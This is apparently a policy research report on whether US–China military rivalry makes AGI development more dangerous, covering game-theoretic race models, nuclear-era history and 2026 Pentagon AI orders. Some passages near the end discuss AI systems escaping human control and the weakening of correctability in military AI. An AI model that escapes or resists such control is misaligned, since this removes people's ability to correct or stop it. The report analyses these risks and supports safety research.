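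Military rivalry plausibly raises enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity may be high. First, the states may already be rivals. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. Second, the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would leave a state insecure, which is hardly true of a new fighter jet. Both reasons would apply to the United States and China if they believed AGI would decide the military balance. Companies probably feel less enmity, since the owners and staff of a losing company can still use the winner's medicines and software.

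The formula also supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead buys safety. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity, and at an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 cuts the probability of disaster from 0.8 to 0.5. But the leader in the model gains nothing from a wider margin of victory, so it uses its whole lead for precautions. A government might prefer to use the lead to get further ahead. Since only the gap between the sides matters, the risk stays the same if rivalry speeds up both equally. The model does not include a timeline, so it bears on how carefully developers test a system and not on how many years remain before AGI.

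### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They drew each team's capability at random from a range and compared three situations, in which teams know no capabilities at all (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions:

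| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all of these cases, risk rises with the number of teams. It also rises with enmity, except when there are only two teams and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Those teams stay completely safe at both levels of enmity. More information about capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised the authors. A team without this information cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just make its own victory more dangerous. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners.

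There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts. In the model, a safety level of 0 means certain disaster, but nobody knows whether a developer that took no precautions would cause one.

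### Luck and secrecy

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model adds luck. Two states compete to build a significant military technology, such as a powerful AI system, and the state with the higher score is more likely to win but can still lose. The size of its advantage depends on what they call decisiveness. A state that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20.

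More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. A race should therefore be fairly safe while nobody knows which methods will work, and become more dangerous as that becomes clear. In 2023 the authors warned that hype about imminent AGI could make states take needless risks, since experts thought such progress was decades away. If states believe newer forecasts of superintelligence as soon as 2027, and think they know how to build it, the same reasoning implies that the race has become more dangerous.

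Luck also changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

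This partly settles the disagreement over openness. Kreps wanted rivals to be able to follow each other's progress. That should help while the outcome is uncertain or one side is far ahead, but it could make things worse in a final sprint between close rivals. Military secrecy might then reduce the pressure to cut corners. However, these models cover only what rivals know about each other's capabilities, and leave out the harm done when secrecy stops outside researchers from finding faults.

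Armstrong and colleagues may also have understated the danger, because in their model only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real race, the loser would be training and testing powerful systems too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk of disaster depend on the loser's precautions as well, both states became less careful. Each state's own precautions slow it down as much as before, but it has less control over whether a disaster happens.

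Careful governments may also lower their safety standards when they compete with careless ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, reasoning that democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy. The assumption is debatable for a disaster that would kill everyone, because autocratic leaders would die too.

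A large lead does not always make a race safer if the loser can still act. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, concludes that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard may use it while still behind. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but if being ahead is very valuable, it prevents a race only when the gap is within certain sizes.

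### When mutual restraint is stable

Promises of restraint will not last if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is depends on the payoffs.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) works out when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates,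 the other's chance falls to x, less than a half.

A country that accelerates alone therefore adds 0.5 − x to its chance of winning, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other. As an illustration, let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.25. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 1.5 before the cost. A country's payoffs are as follows:

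| Choices | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerate alone | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 4 |
| Hold back alone | 4.5 | 2.5 |

When the cost is 1, each country gains by accelerating, whether or not its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. When the cost is 3, neither country gains by breaking a pact of restraint. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that held back alone would get a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is this second type of game.

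The payoffs also determine how much trust restraint requires. If g is the expected gain from accelerating alone and c is the loss from a catastrophe, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 1 − g/c. If g is 1.5 and c is 3, the limit is 50%. If c is 15, the limit is 90%. Governments that think a catastrophe would be very harmful can therefore hold back without trusting each other much, while those that think it would do little harm will not hold back at all.

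Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the whole cost if either accelerates, even when the careful country wins. This assumption favours racing, because a country facing an accelerating rival cannot reduce the danger by being careful and might as well join in. If the cost arose only when an accelerating country won, a careful country might prevent the catastrophe by winning. With the numbers above, it should then hold back even against an accelerating rival once the cost exceeded 6.

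The RAND paper also models a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until one does. With a cost of 1, countries can now sustain restraint if careful development earns more in the meantime. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, two careful countries need to earn only about 0.06 more per round than either would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, they need to earn 0.5 more. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI looks distant, provided that careful development does earn more. It may not, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, which could also make cooperation more attractive.

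Some models build the pessimistic result into their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows the growth of capability, so each state cuts safety work to the minimum. But this measure of security includes no penalty for a disaster. Each state would make the same cuts even if the rivalry coefficient were zero, so the model cannot show that rivalry causes them.

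### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked how bad losing control would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to serve a state's own interests. Their co-authors Aguirre and Risto Uuk are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a moratorium. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. Pausing is completely safe, while a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −C, which can be much worse than total defeat. Armstrong and colleagues' model did not allow for a disaster worse than total defeat.

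The formulas in the appendix give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For two states that are exactly level, the thresholds are roughly as follows:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
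| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, where victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is worth −1.6 or less. A government that thinks human extinction only slightly worse than defeat would therefore race, but if it valued extinction at −10, it would pause even on its own. Between −1.6 and −8.9, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same, as in the RAND coordination game. Doubts about a decisive advantage matter so much because they make restraint easier. In the lower rows, where winning brings less or states are less sure that cutting corners would win, they need less fear of a catastrophe to hold back.

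A lead has mixed effects in this model. Suppose that the winner takes all, the outcome is fairly predictable and one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost from racing. The leader now pauses even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it joins the pause only if C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses while the laggard races, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

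The lead still makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely. Under Subversion the chance is about 6%, because the reckless state usually loses, compared with 15% if both race. But a mutual pause requires more fear of a catastrophe than it would between equally matched states. Once both sides have that much fear, they no longer need to trust each other, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

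The results depend heavily on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk. That figure is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost in speed, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. At a 30% risk, it would fall to 0.6.

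The pause in the model is also unusual because it amounts to a slower, perfectly safe race. Two states that both pause have the same chances of winning as two that both race, and the winner still gets a safe superintelligence. A moratorium that left both states without superintelligence for decades would be worth less to a government that wanted its benefits soon, so the thresholds would be different.

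Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of these events predate the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". They show that many researchers and voters are worried, but the thresholds apply to what governments themselves believe. Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

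Companies can also race against their own interests, even without government involvement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms that may build AGI and finds a set of conditions, which it calls a "suicide region", where competition makes them invest as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. In the model, making firms liable for enough of the damage removes this region. Inspections slow the race during development but can make its last stage less stable.

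### How the arrival date affects risk

These models mostly concern how much care developers take, but racing could also bring AGI forward and leave researchers fewer years to work on alignment. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if superintelligence arrived immediately, with each year of alignment research lowering that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving alignment would take roughly 50 years.

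Waiting also carries risk, because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. McAleese divides these into risks that build up year by year, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, and one-off risks that come with a new technology, such as engineered pandemics. The first kind adds only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, around 300 times less than a year of alignment research removes. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the one-off risks from technologies other than AI at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 points a year, which is larger but still far less than the roughly one point that a year of alignment research removes. But if a very dangerous technology were about to arrive, it could be safer to have superintelligence first.

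Counting from 2022, the risk of human extinction would be 25% if superintelligence arrived in 2047, and 27% if a race brought it forward by two years. If it arrived in 2027, the risk would be 45%, and a race that brought it forward by six months would add half a percentage point. Even that is a large increase when the outcome is extinction, but on these figures the time lost to military rivalry would account for a small part of the total risk.

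McAleese acknowledges that the rate of one point a year is a guess. Progress may slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field. Work done shortly before superintelligence may also be more valuable, because researchers can study systems like the ones that matter. If so, a race that shortened this last stage would do more harm than the average rate implies. During a long delay, however, powerful computers could become cheap enough for many more groups to build superintelligence, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model more teams usually mean more risk. McAleese also expects worse relations between the great powers to increase technological competition and make agreements harder to reach.

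Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the years before AGI from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. Under this assumption, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

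This conclusion depends on Bostrom counting only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assuming that superintelligence could extend their lives enormously. In the simplest version of his argument, where remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400, people should accept any risk of extinction below 97%. Most concern about existential risk comes from what future generations would lose, and someone who gave them weight would accept much longer delays.

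The distinction between the two periods matters even to people who reject those values. If the months just after AGI are the most useful for safety, rivalry does the most damage by preventing a pause at that point. A developer with a lead of a few weeks would lose it by stopping for a year, however long it had taken to build AGI.

### Military and commercial prizes

None of these models separates the military prize from the commercial one. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the prize a military technology, but their equations would be the same for two companies competing over a drug. The RAND model uses a single number for the value of being first, which covers new markets, influence over standards and military advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's advantage combines hostility between the states, benefits that spill over to the loser and the speed at which winning brings military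 power. The models can show that a bigger prize for the winner leads to less caution, but not how much of the prize is military.

The formula for public capabilities can illustrate how much risk military rivalry might add. Suppose that commercial competition alone produces an enmity of 0.5, and that military rivalry raises it to 0.8. The probability of disaster then rises from 60% to 75% if the lead is 0.2, but only from 90% to about 94% if the lead is 0.05. Military rivalry makes less difference in the closer race because commercial competition has already removed most of the precautions. It would matter most where companies still have a large lead or care little about losing.

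Military rivalry could also lead a government to merge its companies into one national project, which would reduce the number of teams but probably increase the enmity between those that remained. In the earlier table, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 lowers the probability of disaster from 45% to 42% when all capabilities are known. The two effects nearly cancel out with these numbers, but slightly different ones could make the merger raise or lower the risk overall.

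All the payoffs in these models are assumptions. Nobody has measured a government's enmity or the value it puts on human survival, and officials within one government may disagree about both. The models also assume that players calculate their best move, but people in role-play exercises may not do this.

Models that treat safety as a single number ignore differences between precautions. Some precautions, such as months of testing before release, take time. Others barely slow a developer down, and some may make a product more useful, since customers, including armed forces, want reliable AI systems that follow instructions. Where precautions also improve performance, a developer that wants to win has no reason to skip them, and these models overstate the danger. The models fit best where a precaution only causes delay, as when a developer holds back a finished system to look for faults that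 may not exist.

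## What earlier arms races and current wars show

Formal models include the assumption that a state takes fewer precautions when it fears a rival. Historians can now check this against earlier arms races by comparing what a government feared with what its rival was actually doing.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the clearest case of rivalry speeding up a dangerous technology. The first calls for an atomic bomb came from émigré physicists who feared that Germany would build one. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard raised the alarm in America, and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch did so in Britain. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of this fear to mid-1942, when the United States was moving from research to trying to build a bomb. That June Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans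 knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme but assumed that German scientists were as able as the Americans and had seen the same possibilities. The warning also helped his case for speeding up his own work.

The Germans knew about as much but drew the opposite conclusion. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in the same month. His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Being at war was not enough to start a race, because the Germans did not expect a bomb in time and, as Wellerstein notes, thought it very unlikely that anyone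 else would build one.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, answered that the Allies could not accept this as final while definite possibilities remained. Since nobody can prove that a secret project does not exist, this standard would have justified continuing almost whatever the spies found. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, the scientific head of an Allied mission searching captured German laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

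The project continued regardless. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat writes that the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

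By late 1944 the United States had the kind of lead Aschenbrenner wants for AGI, one so large that it could stop and think, but it used the lead to finish the bomb. The war with Japan gave it a reason to hurry that a peacetime government would not have. But the project's purpose had changed from deterring Germany to attacking a country without nuclear weapons, and Wellerstein stresses that the change was gradual, so there was no obvious moment to reconsider. A government racing to AGI might likewise find a new reason to continue when its original reason disappears.

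In the Bulletin article, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. They also argue that the project led both the United States and the Soviet Union to get nuclear weapons sooner, because the Soviets could not have built their bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets.

### A safety check during a race

The Manhattan Project also faced a possible existential risk. The physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere, and he took the problem to Hans Bethe and other colleagues, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

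The main worry was nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released could heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse. The reaction would spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. The physicists concluded that it would always lose energy faster. A 1946 report on the calculations, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The report deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. Even so, the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains, and the margin was that narrow only at temperatures far higher than the bombs then planned could produce. But a year after the first test, the report still described the argument as complex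 and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and it recommended further work.

So people in a race did stop to check whether they were about to destroy the world. But a few physicists could do the check by hand, and the result was the one they wanted. It is much harder to know what they would have done if the check had required a year of experiments while they still believed Germany was ahead. They could also rely on a well-tested theory of how nuclei repel each other, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

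### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird that the CIA published, blames Soviet secrecy, the boasts of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and biased analysis for this belief. The worst exaggerations came from the US Air Force, the service most likely to gain funding from a large missile threat.

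The figures below come from Bird and Bird and from three declassified US State Department estimates: *National Intelligence Estimate*, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) and *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963).

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Early forecast for mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| 1960 forecast for mid-1961, Air Force | About 200 |
| 1960 forecast for mid-1961, Army and Navy | About 50 |
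| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 |
| Mid-1961, Air Force dissent from the September estimate | About 50 |
| 1963, total for the first type of Soviet ICBM | 4 |

The missile gap in 1961 favoured the United States, which had about 40 ICBMs. The declassified US estimate from that year puts the Soviet force at 10 to 25. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser to the government at the time, later wrote that the 1961 estimate had put it at exactly four, but the figure of four launchers appears in the 1963 estimate.

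As with the German bomb, analysts had to prove a negative. A few photographs could show that a missile site existed, but showing that the Soviet Union had hardly any required satellite coverage of most of the country. British analysts made better estimates of the Soviet ICBM force from much the same raw intelligence because they started from different assumptions. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the AI inside it is, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AGI could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

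Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. The Bulletin article argues that this haste brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. The false estimates were not the only reason for the haste. The Soviet missile test was real, and a 1968 draft in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it". By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 working launchers, so part of the predicted threat did appear, but later than predicted.

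Scholars also disagree about how much each superpower was responding to the other. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites work from the 1970s by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and by Colin Gray. Wohlstetter denied that the United States had been the main cause of the arms race, and Gray explained arms competition by each nation's particular circumstances. If they were right, some of the weapons would have been built even without the rivalry, just as some AI models would be built without one.

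There is better evidence that a crisis can weaken caution. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites Scott Sagan's research on Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the Air Force rushed its new Minuteman missiles to readiness during the Cuban missile crisis. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could have launched them without authority. The Air Force had safeguards against this but compromised them to have the missiles ready sooner.

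### Agreements with and without inspection

Rotblat recalled that the physicist Niels Bohr was worrying in 1944 about a nuclear arms race between East and West. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, named after its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, to prevent such a race. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect for violations. No country could veto punishment for violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

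The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs destroyed first and controls afterwards. It was already working on its own bomb, and under the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, it would have had to stop while the United States still had a monopoly. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The plan failed because neither side would accept being weaker while it waited for the other to keep its promise. Lack of inspection was not the cause, since the plan included extensive verification. A country that led in AGI would face the same difficulty if it offered to share control later.

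The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a state can secretly break an arms agreement when others cannot check its compliance. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it within an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

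The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had not believed it. American restraint was real, but without inspections it did not reassure the Soviet side. AI poses a similar problem because a data centre, like a vaccine plant, can serve both civilian and military purposes.

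Other agreements worked for a time. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and scrapped many that they had built or begun. Battleships are hard to hide, and the limits held until Japan left the system at the end of 1936. But the treaty limited the size of each cruiser and not the number, so the navies competed to build more cruisers. An agreement that limited data centres might similarly lead states to compete to develop better algorithms.

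The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further, committing the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700, while each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Rivals can therefore carry out demanding inspections. But these two agreed to them four decades into the nuclear age, when each had long been able to destroy the other, whereas an agreement on AGI would have to come before either side had it.

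### Arms races and war

Political scientists have compared many disputes to see whether arms races lead to war. In a 1979 study, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand.

| | Became a war | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 23 | 5 |
| Without an arms race | 3 | 68 |

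Wallace found that war followed 82% of the disputes with an arms race and 4% of those without one, but his method overstated the connection. He counted each pair of countries in a world war as a separate case, so two wars supplied many of the data points. He also multiplied the two countries' military growth rates, so a very fast build-up by one side could count as a race. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with different rules and found that a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and that about three-quarters of the wars followed no such build-up.

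Even a strong association would not prove that arms races cause wars. Two states that expect to fight over territory will buy weapons and may then fight, in which case their rivalry caused both the arms race and the war. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, which found that arms races within an existing rivalry go with a markedly higher probability of war. That is less reassuring for the United States and China, which are already rivals. But the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because the most bitter rivalries may produce both more weapons and more wars.

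These studies concern only one route to catastrophe. They did not measure whether an arms race speeds up technological progress or makes developers less careful, the two effects that matter most for the risk of losing control of AI.

### Today's battlefields

Current wars could also push the great powers to compete over AI. Kempkey and colleagues examined this possibility in August 2026 as part of a wider study of wars other than those between great powers, including civil and proxy wars. They reviewed research and historical cases to judge whether each danger they considered was likely to grow, but did not estimate by how much.

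The main example is Ukraine. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of the flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The war has cut the development time for such systems from years to months. The technology also spreads because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange parts, designs and lessons from the fighting. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. As drones proved effective, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous weapons, drone defences and AI for command.

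Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and think it likely that competition will intensify as a result. They are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely, calling the increase "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, and weapons that favour the defender tend to make war less attractive. Much of the new spending may also have little to do with any particular war.

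Even if battlefield AI intensifies competition, it may not make states want AGI, because drones like these need only small, narrow programs. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 RAND assessment that AI may favour whichever side can field large numbers of cheap machines. If so, rivals would compete mainly over factories and components, except in work that relies on general-purpose models, such as intelligence analysis.

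Kempkey and colleagues also ask whether these wars could make loss of control over AI more likely. An army under pressure might use a powerful AI system before testing it properly, or a government short of staff might let one make decisions that officials used to make. They call this the most speculative part of their study. The argument depends on countries and armed groups outside the great powers obtaining AI capable enough to escape control. It also depends on safety measures slowing their systems down, but armies at war have their own reasons to prefer weapons that behave predictably.

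### Limits of the comparison

There are few historical cases, and writers return to the Manhattan Project and the missile gap because they make good warnings. Cases where a state had a dangerous rival and did not race, such as Germany in 1942, attract less attention, so nobody can tell from the famous examples how often rivalry leads to a race.

These cases also provide no evidence about the risk of losing control of an AI system, because a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or in the wrong hands but cannot resist its owner.

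The atomic bomb also had no commercial market. The US government paid for the whole Manhattan Project, and no private investor would have spent 0.4% of the country's output on it in 1944. Without the fear of Germany, the bomb would probably have arrived years later. AGI would have paying customers even if the United States and China were not rivals, so military rivalry is likely to speed it up less than it sped up the bomb.

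## What the United States has ordered and paid for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. The programme would have given leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies government contracts lasting many years. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority for orders, which obliges manufacturers to fill them before anyone else's. Such a programme would have supported two links of the chain, because the state would have wanted AGI because of China and would have got money and chips to developers sooner.

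None of the main laws and orders since then creates such a programme. Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee on AGI, and Donald Trump compared a science programme to the Manhattan Project. Most of the other directives require the armed forces to use models that companies already sell and to acquire them faster.

### The Pentagon's orders

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent commanders a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

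Hegseth described a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and wanted the United States to build on its lead in "integrating this technology". The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, gave the aim as extending the lead in "military AI deployment". In this race, companies set the pace of innovation, and armed forces compete to use what the companies produce.

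As Hegseth describes them, none of his seven lead projects involves training a new general-purpose model. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial models.

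In April, Hegseth told senators that "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Good Morning America, 2026). The uses he named were targeting and domain awareness (knowing what is happening in an area). Better models would improve both, but neither requires AGI.

Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Because the 30 days begin only after a company has released a model, the rule could bring AGI closer only through the money the Pentagon pays for prompt access. The Pentagon was also far behind. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how agencies that still use aircraft designed in the 1950s were struggling to keep up with models that improve within months.

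The orders affect the time available for safety work more directly. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Military testers may have only a few weeks to learn how a new model behaves on a classified network or in a targeting system, which makes accidents more likely. But the rule does not shorten the tests that a company runs before release, which would have to catch a model capable of escaping control.

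One sentence in the memorandum seems to address AI safety directly. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would take this to mean that the Pentagon will use systems that may not do what their users intend. But Hegseth did not define alignment, and the word may be management jargon for getting every office to agree on a plan. The second meaning seems somewhat more likely, because the sentence comes between a remark about measuring adoption rates and an order to track how quickly projects deploy, and elsewhere Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that match other policies. Either way, an official who held back a model to check it would be going against the secretary's stated priorities.

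In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". That definition leaves out whether people can correct or stop a system. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that Congress's auditors found the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The vacancies fit the claim that competition crowds out caution, but they could also be due to nobody in charge caring about the office.

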